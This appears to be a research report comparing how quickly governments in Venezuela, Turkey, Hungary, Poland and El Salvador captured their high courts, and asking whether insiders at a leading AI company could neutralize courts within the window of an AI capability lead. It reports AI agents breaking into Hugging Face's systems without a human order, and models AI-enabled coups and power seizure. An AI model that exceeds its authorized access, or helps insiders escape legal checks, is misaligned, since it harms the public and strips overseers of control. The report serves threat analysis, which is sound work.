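V-Dem's wider measure of democracy fell much further in Hungary. The country's liberal democracy score dropped from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023, while the EU average stayed near 0.73, according to EPICENTER (2026), a network of European think tanks. EPICENTER lists the three steepest declines as judicial independence, freedom of expression and clean elections. Rohlfing and Wind (2022) question whether V-Dem and similar indices can register autocratic legalism in Hungary and Poland. Hungary's scores suggest that these indices register the damage but not where it occurred.

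Sobreira gives Poland a liberal democracy score of 0.81 for 2014 and 0.42 for 2022. Scores eight years apart cannot date a capture that took 13 months.

### What the four cases can separate

| | Venezuela | Turkey | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could amend the constitution without other parties or a referendum | no | no | yes | no |
| Seats on the high court that the ruling side filled in its first year | 20 of 20 | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
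| Friendly head of state within the first year | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Changed the constitution by referendum | yes | yes | no | no |
| Leader or party had governed before | no | no | yes | yes |
| Member of the EU | no | no | yes | yes |
| Leader fell out with an ally who had influence over the judges | yes | yes | no | no |

The last four rows all separate Hungary and Poland, which gained control fastest, from Venezuela and Turkey. Any of these four differences could explain why Hungary and Poland were faster, and no statistical method can distinguish their effects with only four countries.

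Events inside each country help explain the differences, and the clearest mechanism is a quarrel with an ally. In Venezuela, the government's appointees became a majority 59 months before it had control, because Luis Miquilena broke with Chávez and some of the judges went with him. In Turkey, the government's appointees became a majority on the Constitutional Court at least 54 months before it controlled the judiciary, and in the meantime it was fighting its former allies, Gülen's followers. Orbán and Kaczyński had no such rival among their own appointees. In Hungary, control came at the same time as the majority or up to 20 months later, and in Poland it came two months before the majority.

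Chávez and Erdoğan used referendums because they lacked the votes in parliament. Chávez held his within three months of taking office and Erdoğan after almost eight years, so using a referendum does not determine how quickly a leader neutralizes the courts. There is also no obvious reason a referendum would make judges disobedient afterward.

#### A president and some vacancies

Turkey's AKP lacked the friendly president and early vacancies that helped the ruling parties in the other three cases. Ahmet Necdet Sezer, who appointed all the constitutional judges, stayed in office for the AKP's first 57 months in power. After Abdullah Gül replaced him, the ruling side reached a majority in about 53 months. Poland allows a comparison of two governments under almost the same rules. PiS had President Duda to swear in its judges and reached a majority in 15 months. Tusk's coalition faced two hostile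 presidents and took 33 months to elect a majority, and the president refused to swear in five of those judges. The coalition took longer partly because no seat fell vacant under it until December 2024, and partly because it then chose to elect nobody until March 2026.

Simple arithmetic gives the pace of a government that obeys the rules and fills each seat as it falls vacant. If terms end at an even rate, the time to a majority is

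years = m × L / n

where *n* is the number of seats, *L* the length of a term in years and *m* the smallest number of judges that makes a majority. For Poland's 15 judges with nine-year terms, this gives 8 × 9 / 15, or 4.8 years, which is 58 months. Terms of twelve years, which Hungary introduced under Orbán, would make it 77 months.

PiS was slightly luckier than that, because several terms ended close together. Its lawful appointments alone would have given it a majority after about 49 months, so taking the three disputed seats gave it one roughly 34 months sooner.

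#### Two thirds of parliament

Only Hungary's government could rewrite the constitution alone from its first day, yet it took more than twice as long as Poland's to control the high court. A constitutional majority therefore doesn't explain fast capture, but it did let a government respond to defeats more quickly. Orbán's parliament could respond to a defeat with an amendment within three to ten weeks. Chávez took 21 months to get from the 2002 ruling on the coup to the law that enlarged the tribunal, and the AKP took more than two years to get from its near-closure to the referendum.

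This may also explain why Orbán was in less of a hurry. His government could get around the court by amending the constitution, so controlling the court was less urgent. PiS could not amend the constitution, so the tribunal could have blocked its whole program, and PiS attacked it within days of taking office.

#### Practice

PiS had tried before. When it first governed, from 2005 to 2007, the tribunal blocked many of its initiatives and, according to Sobreira, emerged from the conflict with more authority. The constitution was the same then, and the president, Lech Kaczyński, was the party leader's twin brother, so a friendly president was not enough. Three things had changed by 2015, and all probably helped: PiS had its own majority instead of a quarrelsome coalition, five tribunal seats were about to fall vacant, and the party knew from experience that the tribunal could block it. Counting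 the two earlier years in office would raise Poland's time from 13 months to about 37, slightly more than Hungary's 34.

#### Outside courts and stubborn judges

EU membership should have slowed capture, because it gave threatened judges a foreign court to turn to. It protected Poland's Supreme Court, but the governments had captured Hungary's constitutional court and Poland's tribunal before any European ruling could save them. The EU's financial pressure came later still. International IDEA's *The state of democracy in Europe* describes a turning point in February 2022, when the EU's Court of Justice dismissed Hungary's and Poland's challenges to a rule that links EU money to the rule of law. The EU could then withhold billions of euros. By then, Orbán had been in office for nearly twelve years and PiS for more than six.

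The table has no row for resistance by judges, because all four high courts resisted at some point. Resistance clearly slowed the governments, and in Poland it delayed the replacement of the tribunal's president by about nine and a half months. But Sobreira starts from the hypothesis that leaders set out to tame courts when the courts obstruct them. If that is right, a defiant ruling helps to provoke capture as well as delaying it. Chávez's government enlarged the tribunal after it ruled against him, and nobody can know whether he would have left it alone if the judges had convicted the officers.

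### El Salvador's first day

El Salvador, which is not in the table, is a test of these explanations and provides a lower limit on how long the act of capture takes. Nayib Bukele became president on 1 June 2019 with few allies in the Legislative Assembly. In February 2020 he entered the chamber with soldiers to demand that deputies approve a loan. The Supreme Court, still independent, declared this unconstitutional and told him not to use the army for politics. Two months later, when the court's Constitutional Chamber ruled against his pandemic measures, he announced that he would not obey it.

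In February 2021 Bukele's party won 56 of the 84 seats, a two-thirds majority. On 1 May, the day it took office, the new Assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber. Its members accused the judges of obstructing the response to the pandemic. Bukele's allies quickly appointed replacements. In September the new judges ruled that he could run for a second term in a row, although the constitution was meant to prevent it, and he won in 2024.

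The majority date and the effective control date are therefore the same, 23 months after the start date. V-Dem's experts recorded the change in the year it happened. Sobreira reports that the judicial constraints index fell from 0.5 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2021 and 0.02 by 2024. The scores are a much better measure of timing when a government neutralizes a court in a day than when it does so in stages.

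Measured from the start date, El Salvador took 23 months, longer than Poland, but Bukele spent that time waiting for an election, and removing the judges took one sitting. Measured from when each government first had the votes or legal powers it used, El Salvador was the fastest. It took less than a day to reach a majority, compared with five months in Venezuela (from the election of the constituent assembly), 15 months in Poland, about 16 months in Turkey (from the referendum) and 34 months in Hungary.

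That order follows how each government treated sitting judges. El Salvador and Venezuela removed all of them. Poland kept three elected judges from taking their seats, while Turkey and Hungary mostly added seats and waited for vacancies. The speed of a capture depended more on whether the government was prepared to dismiss sitting judges than on the size of its majority.

Like Bukele, Orbán had two thirds of parliament, but he did not dismiss the court. One difference is that El Salvador's constitution then required two successive assemblies to approve any amendment, so Bukele could not amend it to get around a hostile court as Orbán could. Another is public support. Bukele's approval rating stayed above 75 percent, and Chávez had won a referendum with 88 percent shortly before his allies emptied Venezuela's court. Orbán and Kaczyński never had support on that scale.

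The legality of the dismissals is disputed. The political scientist Martin Nilsson argues that they technically complied with the constitution, whose drafters had not expected one party to hold both the presidency and two thirds of the Assembly. Sobreira, who cites Nilsson, calls the power the deputies used dubious.

### Attempts that never finish

The four control figures average 70 months if Turkey's is the 164 months for its courts as a whole. That average is a poor guide to how long the next attempt will take, because the table includes only governments that succeeded. It omits governments that failed or lost power halfway, almost all of which would have needed longer than they had.

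Statisticians call such a duration *censored* because observation stopped before it ended, so we know only that it is longer than the time recorded. Suppose eight governments try to capture their high courts, with the invented numbers below.

| Month | What happens | Attempts still running just before | Estimated chance that a court is still free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | First capture | 8 | 7/8 = 88% |
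| 20 | One government loses office | 7 | 88% |
| 30 | Second capture | 6 | 88% × 5/6 = 73% |
| 40 | One government loses office | 5 | 73% |
| 48 | Third capture | 4 | 73% × 3/4 = 55% |
| 60 | Records end for one attempt, still running | 3 | 55% |
| 72 | One government loses office | 2 | 55% |
| 90 | Records end for the last attempt, still running | 1 | 55% |

The last column uses all eight attempts to estimate the chance that a court is still free. At each capture, it multiplies the previous chance by the share of running attempts that did not succeed that month. An attempt leaves the count once its clock stops. After 90 months, a court still has a better than even chance of being free, so this group has no median time to capture. A study of only the three successes, which took 12, 30 and 48 months, would conclude that capturing a court takes 30 months on average.

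The method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, assumes that the governments that lost office would have been as likely to succeed as the others if they had stayed. This may overstate their chances, because a strong court can help an opposition win. Its estimates also describe what would happen if no government ever lost power. In practice, three of the eight governments (38 percent) succeeded within 48 months, compared with the 45 percent that the last column implies.

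Real censored attempts are easy to find. One is PiS's first period in government, which lasted about 24 months. Another began in Israel in January 2023, when Benjamin Netanyahu's justice minister announced changes to the Supreme Court. The changes would have required the votes of 12 of the 15 judges to strike down a law, let 61 of the 120 deputies override such a ruling, and given the governing coalition control over judicial appointments. Huge protests followed. The court was still a check on the government about a year after the announcement, when on 1 January 2024 it struck down the part that parliament had passed, which limited judges' power to overturn unreasonable government decisions.

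In a third case, Brazil, Nord and colleagues find that Jair Bolsonaro's attempts to undermine the judiciary ended when he lost the 2022 election after four years in office. A Brazilian court later convicted him over an attempted coup.

Even the main table contains entries marked "not reached". Turkey's Constitutional Court still rules against the government after 288 months, and Poland's Supreme Court was still not under control when PiS left office after 96 months. Replacing these entries with a number, or leaving them out, would make both governments look faster than they were.

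Selection can also make takeovers look slower, because a list of famous gradual ones leaves out El Salvador, where the decisive step took a day. But adding one fast success would change the estimate much less than adding the failures, which nobody has collected systematically. Many failures were probably never recognized as attempts, because a court or a coalition partner stopped the plan before it reached parliament.

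### Which checks fall first

A much larger sample gives some evidence about the order of events, though not their speed. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) covers 69 periods of decline that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. It tracks 31 V-Dem indicators in three groups: checks by other state institutions, such as courts and legislatures; by media and civil society; and by voters. State institutions usually declined first, then media and civil society, and finally elections. Sato and colleagues had expected media and civil society to weaken first, based on Juan Linz's work on the breakdown of democracies.

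Their method, *pairwise domination analysis*, comes from evolutionary biology. It compares two indicators at a time, both on a scale from 0 to 4. An indicator that is higher than the other in more than half of the observations counts as declining later. Each indicator's score is the number of indicators that dominate it minus the number it dominates.

The method can list one institution as declining before another even when both fell together. Suppose that a country's high court stands at 3 and its voting rights at 4, and both drop one point in the same year. The method lists the court as the earlier decliner because voting rights scored higher both before and after the drop. Sato and colleagues state that they assume a given level means the same thing on every indicator. Some of the order they found may therefore reflect where indicators usually start.

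The indicators fell in almost the same order in the 62 countries where democracy broke down and the seven where it survived. However, oversight of the executive, the legislature's investigations and the independence of the election authority all tended to fall earlier where democracy broke down. With only seven survivors, the difference is suggestive at most. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study, uses 63 episodes up to 2022 and finds the same general order.

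The 62 breakdowns are about nine in ten of the completed episodes, not of all attempts, because the dataset includes a country only after its scores have fallen substantially and so omits governments that a court stopped early. The 2022 study also left out 12 episodes that were still running. If all 12 democracies survived, the share of breakdowns would be 62 of 81, or 77 percent, and if all 12 failed it would be 91 percent.

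Hungary and Poland fit the order well. Orbán controlled the audit office and the media regulator within four months, and PiS controlled the prosecutors within three. Turkey fits badly because, as Sobreira notes, its liberal democracy score fell from 0.53 in 2003 to 0.30 in 2013, while judicial constraints held up until 2016. The study cannot show whether a typical court falls in one year or ten, because it merges all consecutive years in which nothing changed. It does this so that slow countries do not dominate the results.

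### Why the United States could fall faster than Hungary

V-Dem's comparison measures how long countries' liberal democracy scores took to fall, not how long governments took to capture the courts. Nord and colleagues found that the United States' score fell by 24 percent in 2025, after slipping in 2024. It has dropped from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 now. A decline of that size took Hungary more than four years, Serbia eight, and India and Turkey about ten.

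V-Dem counts those years from the beginning of each country's decline, not from the start date in the table. For Turkey, the count starts several years after Erdoğan's party took office. For the United States, it starts in 2024, the year before Donald Trump returned to the presidency.

Half of the liberal democracy index covers elections, freedom of expression, freedom of association, the right to vote and whether elected officials hold power. The other half covers civil rights and the rule of law, checks by the legislature, and checks by the courts. The judicial constraints index is only one of these components, and high court independence is only part of it. A government can therefore lower the overall score quickly without touching the high court.

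That is roughly what the American figures show:

| United States | Earlier score | Score in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | 0.86 in 2024 | 0.61 | −0.25 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 in 2023 | 0.73 | −0.21 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 in 2023 | 0.82 | −0.12 |
| Judicial constraints | 0.90 in 2024 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

V-Dem's index for Congress fell four times as much as its judicial index. Its rating of how likely Congress or another body was to question the executive's misconduct fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its ratings of high court independence and of the government's compliance with court rulings also fell, but the judicial index was still higher in 2025 than Hungary's in 2024 or Venezuela's in 1998.

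Congress could weaken that fast because its members were free to stop using their powers. A legislature controlled by the president's party can give up oversight without passing a law or replacing a member. But a president who wants to change a court with life-tenured judges has to wait for vacancies, add seats with the help of Congress or defy the court's rulings.

The index may also understate a country's decline in a year without a national election. V-Dem rates the quality of elections only when they take place, so the American scores for 2025 still use the ratings from the 2024 vote.

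## How long an AI lead might last

An AI lead is the time the nearest rival needs to match the AI capability of the leading developer or state. Leads among the best public models of late 2026 range from a few weeks to about two months. Researchers disagree about whether leads would stay that short once AI systems did most AI research.

### Lead, window and response time

The *window* is the period in which a lead gives its holder a decisive practical advantage, such as the ability to break into computer networks that nobody else can defend. A company whose models are too weak to overpower anyone has no window, even if it is a year ahead. The *response time* is how long rivals, governments or the public need to notice the advantage and counter it effectively. A window that would have lasted a year ends early if the government finds out in the second month and takes over the company's data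 centers.

A leading AI company may also have an advantage over people who are not its rivals, such as regulators and journalists. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society, argues that the danger of a coup is greater when one project is far ahead. The danger is still serious when several companies have similar models, it argues, because executives or officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves. Regulators and newspapers use the models on public sale, which can be much weaker than the ones a company runs internally, even if a competitor is only a week behind.

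### What three months are worth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models by *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days over its whole record and every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the doubling time was about 3.6 months and the best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours.

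If horizons double every *D* months, a developer with a lead of *L* months has a horizon 2^(L/D) times as long as its rival's:

| Doubling time | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (whole record) | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 4.3 months (since 2023) | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
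| 1 month (hypothetical) | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |

These ratios depend only on the doubling time, which is more reliable than the horizons in METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the ratio for a three-month lead between 1.7 and 1.9. Nobody knows how large the ratio must be to give a decisive advantage.

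The table assumes that both developers always move at the same speed. A leader whose own AI speeds up its research would pull away for as long as the rival lacked AI of that quality. Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times faster when it reaches some level of capability, and the rival, three months behind, gets the same boost when it reaches that level. An *ordinary month* is the progress a developer makes in a month at the old speed. The gap starts at three ordinary months. In each of the next three months the leader makes ten ordinary months of progress and the rival makes one, so the gap grows to 3 + 3 × 9, or 30. It stays at 30 once the rival speeds up too, and the rival is still only three calendar months behind.

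Suppose that an advantage is decisive at 12 ordinary months of progress, and that the possible improvements run out after 60. The gap passes 12 after one month. The leader hits the ceiling at six months, the rival starts to close in, and the gap drops below 12 at 7.8 months. A three-month lead has therefore produced a window of decisive advantage lasting almost seven months. If research had become only twice as fast, the gap would have peaked at six ordinary months and the window would never have opened. In this model the largest gap is the lead multiplied by the speed-up, so a short lead is decisive only if the speed-up is large.

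### The race in the autumn of 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, relaunched its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine sets of tests in coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

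Carbon held first place for twelve days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 replaced it on 9 November, US time, according to ifanr's *刚刚，Claude Fable 5.2 登顶世界第一，一夜斩杀 Opus 5.5* (2026), and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists it at 65. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The next day Google reached 61 with Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

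The speed at which developers gain points allows a rough conversion of a lead into months. OpenAI gained its five points in about two and a half months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's best large model drew level with GPT-6 Astra on 30 September, having gained 23 points in a little over seven months. At two to three points a month, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and Google is between one and two months. Google had released no large model in those seven months, so a rival that looks far behind may not have published its latest work.

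The choice of tests can create or remove a lead of this size. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied on the September version of the index, but GPT-6 Astra was seven points ahead on the October version. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in early September, but it was at least two points ahead on the October version. None of these models had changed in the meantime.

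*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are further back. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had not yet released the weights, scored 46 in October, 12 points behind the leader, or about four to six months at the same rate of two to three points a month. The best models already available for download scored 32, which put them 26 points, or about nine to thirteen months, behind. The gap had been three points on the previous version of the index, and it probably grew because the new version relies more on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for. Kimi K3.1 Pro still had the highest score of any model on one of the nine sets of tests, which covers work in a computer terminal. Small open models also do well against small closed ones. Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on one powerful computer, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

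The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap is also a rough public measure of the American lead over China. It also limits how far the public can fall behind. If every leading American company stopped selling its models, people could still use downloaded models that were about a year behind.

### What outsiders can't see

Companies use their newest models before they release them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that the time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart, although the uncertainty on the second figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. A company that kept a model like the second to itself for those two and a half months would have had a model with more than twice the time horizon of any public one. Internal use also involves far more computing power. Peter Wildeford,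 a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, loosely guesses that the difference is "like 10,000x". No developer has published how many months its internal models are ahead of its public ones.

In the best outside look at Anthropic's progress, published in November, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company with access to internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews with employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Across models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times. Anthropic's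 higher figure may mean that it is pulling away, or only that its earlier scores were too low or that it tunes its models less to the tests.

The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz points out that one could still argue from public models alone that the speed of progress had barely changed, but that including internal models makes the case for acceleration much stronger. Even specialists had underestimated the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster this year.

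The same investigation gives one measure of response time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. Anthropic had invited the reviewers in, but investigating a company that wanted to hide its models would take longer, unless the company used them in a way that everybody could see.

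### If AI does the research

Forethought's report argues that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could gain "a huge capabilities advantage over its rivals" through a feedback loop. More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, and the extra copies make the software more efficient still. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models this loop compresses many years of progress into months.

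The loop accelerates only if new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. After one doubling of efficiency, twice as many AI researchers are at work, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times more efficient, take this long:

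| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | 54 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 6 months |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 3 months |

Tom Davidson and his Forethought colleague Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6, a range that includes every row of the table. They gave about a 60 percent chance that such a loop would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. For both figures, they assumed that AI can already do all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. A three-month lead would equal more than nine months of progress at the ordinary pace in the first case and more than 30 in the second.

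The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, about nine months pass between AI that outperforms the best human programmers and AI that outperforms people at every mental task. The scenario imagines only one path and gives no range. Mowshowitz interprets METR's findings to mean that the real world is several months ahead of the scenario, and possibly less than a year from AI that improves itself without people. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These are forecasts of when AI might start improving itself, and they don't cover how far ahead that would put the leader.

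### Why leads may stay small

The parts of research that AI hasn't sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose programming takes half of a team's time, and choosing, running and interpreting experiments takes the other half. If AI made programming instantaneous and changed nothing else, the team would work twice as fast, and no further improvement in programming would help. To make the team ten times faster, AI would have to take over at least nine tenths of the work. Experiments also need chips, and a million AI researchers sharing one data center may spend most of their time waiting for results.

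Nobody has yet found the point at which this stops progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it is.

The evidence of acceleration also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which research is worth doing is closer to those tasks than to coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own daily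 work. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that slower growth is the better measure of useful ability, a lead of a few months is worth less than the first table suggests.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the broadest version of the sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On that view, a company with a one-year lead could spend all of it persuading hospitals, banks and ministries to install its product. This is a good argument about economic power, but it is weaker when applied to a small group that uses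 its own models for hacking or planning, since that group doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them.

A lead also widens only if rivals can't use AI to speed up their own research in the same way. OpenAI and Google use AI in their research too, and there is no sign in the autumn's rankings that Anthropic's faster research had left them behind. Its lead in public models was still under two months. But a rival that gets the same speed-up three months later stays three months behind, and in the worked example a three-month lead was enough for a window of nearly seven months.

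### Five window lengths

Opinions on how long an AI lead might last vary too widely for a single estimate, so this report uses five lengths as test cases. The shortest matches the current race, and nothing suggests that the present lead would be decisive. The longest is an upper limit that no current evidence supports. The seven-month case depends entirely on a speed-up that has not happened.

| Window | What would have to be true |
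|---|---|
| 1 month | Rivals keep matching each other as quickly as they did in October and November 2026, and the small gap is somehow decisive |
| 4 months | A developer keeps a decisive model to itself, and outsiders need about as long to find out as METR did |
| 7 months | A three-month lead meets a tenfold speed-up in research, as in the worked example |
| 12 months | The leading companies act together or merge, and everyone else depends on open-weight models about a year behind |
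| 36 months | Rivals also lose access to chips or talent, and no government or public response succeeds |

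## Whether courts could be captured within that time

Only the longest of the five windows, 36 months, is longer than the 13 months that PiS needed to control Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. If insiders at an AI company (the few people who control its strongest models) broke the law during a shorter lead and needed as long as PiS did, they would still face working courts when the lead ran out. The opposite view, that a lead would put them beyond the law, has three premises:

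1. Insiders would need to neutralize the courts, because otherwise somebody could stop or punish them.
2. AI would speed up the work of capturing a court.
3. The shortened time would fit inside the window.

If insiders could ignore the judges, they would not need to capture the courts, and their position may be stronger than the argument implies.

### Outrunning a court

Courts mostly rule on things that have already happened, so a group that moved fast enough might finish before any judge reacted. Times in the table run from the disputed act in the first seven cases and from the filing in the three lawsuits against companies.

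| Case | Time to a ruling |
|---|---|
| Turkey's Constitutional Court orders an end to the Twitter block, 2014 | 2 weeks |
| The same court annuls parts of the law on the judicial council, 2014 | under 2 months |
| Poland's tribunal annuls the law on its own procedure, 2016 | 2.4 months |
| The EU's Court of Justice suspends Poland's early retirement of judges, 2018 | 3.5 months |
| Turkey's court annuls the headscarf amendment, 2008 | 4 months |
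| Venezuela's tribunal clears the officers accused over the coup, 2002 | 4 months |
| Hungary's court annuls the lower retirement age for judges, 2012 | 6.5 months |
| xAI against OpenAI, 2025–26 | 9 months |
| Elon Musk against OpenAI, 2024–26 | 21 months |
| United States against Google over its search monopoly, 2020–24 | 45 months |

*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) describes the end of a $150 billion claim against OpenAI and its chief executive. Four weeks later, a judge dismissed a suit in which Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). The Google figure covers only the time until a judge ruled that the company had broken the law.

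If the window had been one month, every ruling in the table except the order on Twitter would have come too late. Within seven months, all the high courts would have ruled, but none of the three company cases would have been decided. Secrecy adds to the delay. If outsiders took 113 days to discover a hidden project, as long as METR took to publish its review of Anthropic's models, and a court then took four months to rule, the ruling would come after almost eight months.

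Lawsuits between companies are a poor guide to how fast the state can move against a crime. Police can arrest a suspect long before a verdict, and a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, unless the judge extends it, while the court prepares a fuller hearing. The fastest response may come from the legislature rather than a judge. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, legislators voted against it within about three hours, and he lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

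Some writers argue that insiders would face few legal obstacles. Tech Policy Press reports that after OpenAI's agents intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face did not sue but formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. In the article's view, no criminal offense squarely fitted what the agents had done. This gap is real, but it concerns agents that acted without a person ordering the break-in. An executive who ordered one would be committing an ordinary crime. The forum post *AI Labs Wouldn’t be Convicted of Treason or Sedition* is weaker support. It argues from precedent that courts would not convict people merely for building dangerous AI, but it defines sedition as using or planning to use force against the government, and insiders who tried to seize power would meet that definition.

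Another gap in liability is that nobody could collect a judgment for harm so disruptive that the legal system stopped working. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points this out in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. An article in Noema concedes the same problem while proposing strict liability for dangerous AI, which would apply even to a company that took reasonable precautions. This gap would protect insiders only if they had already brought down the courts, along with much of what gives a company's shares and contracts their value.

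Insiders could therefore get through a short window without capturing any court, but courts could still try them afterward. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges for most US federal crimes, so they could charge an offense committed in a seven-month window more than four years after the lead ended. Brazil convicted Jair Bolsonaro 32 months after he left office. To be safe for that long, insiders would have to control the courts or use the window to gain some other power that judges could not check.

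### Which steps AI could speed up

Forethought expects that a leader with exclusive access to a large and skilled AI workforce could use it to find legal loopholes, form alliances and dismantle checks on their power while keeping plausible deniability. The time this would save depends on how much of the work of capturing courts is of that kind.

Poland's 400 days, from 16 November 2015 to 20 December 2016, divide into eight periods:

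| Period | Days | What happened | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Nov – 2 Dec 2015 | 16 | The Sejm voided the October elections and chose five other judges | preparation |
| 2 – 9 Dec | 7 | The tribunal ruled on the seats and on the government's first law | judges |
| 9 – 28 Dec | 19 | The government passed a law on how the tribunal worked | preparation |
| 28 Dec – 9 Mar 2016 | 72 | The judges reviewed that law and annulled it | judges |
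| 9 Mar – 22 Jul | 135 | The Sejm prepared and passed a replacement | preparation |
| 22 Jul – 11 Aug | 20 | The judges annulled a key clause of the replacement | judges |
| 11 Aug – 29 Nov | 110 | The tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, served out his term | calendar |
| 29 Nov – 20 Dec | 21 | The Sejm passed the last laws and President Duda appointed an acting president of the tribunal | preparation |

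Preparation took 191 days and everything else took 209. If AI made preparation *s* times faster and changed nothing else, the capture would take

days = 209 + 191 / s

Doubling the speed of drafting, planning and vetting would shorten the capture to 10 months, and a tenfold speed-up would shorten it to 7.5. If those tasks took no time, the capture would still take 6.9 months.

These estimates overstate how much time AI could save. The preparation periods include committee sittings, political bargaining and votes, which no drafting tool can shorten much. The sum also counts the wait for Rzepliński's term to end as 110 days whenever it began, but the term ended on a fixed date, so a government that had finished its laws in May would have waited longer. The total is therefore 13 months however quickly the government prepared its laws.

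PiS had tried to end Rzepliński's presidency early with its first law, which would have removed him from the post by early March 2016. The judges annulled that provision because parliament could not cut short a term in this way, so better drafting would probably not have saved it.

Labour had even less to do with the 34 months Hungary took. The government spent the first 460 days amending the old constitution, adopting a new one and seating five new judges. It then waited 580 days (19 months) for sitting judges to reach the age limit, and doing the earlier work faster would not have made them reach it sooner. Orbán's parliament could have created 17 seats instead of 15, which would have given his side a majority of nine by September 2011. It had the votes for this and needed no extra staff. It presumably held back because of the political damage, or because it could already get around the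 court by amending the constitution.

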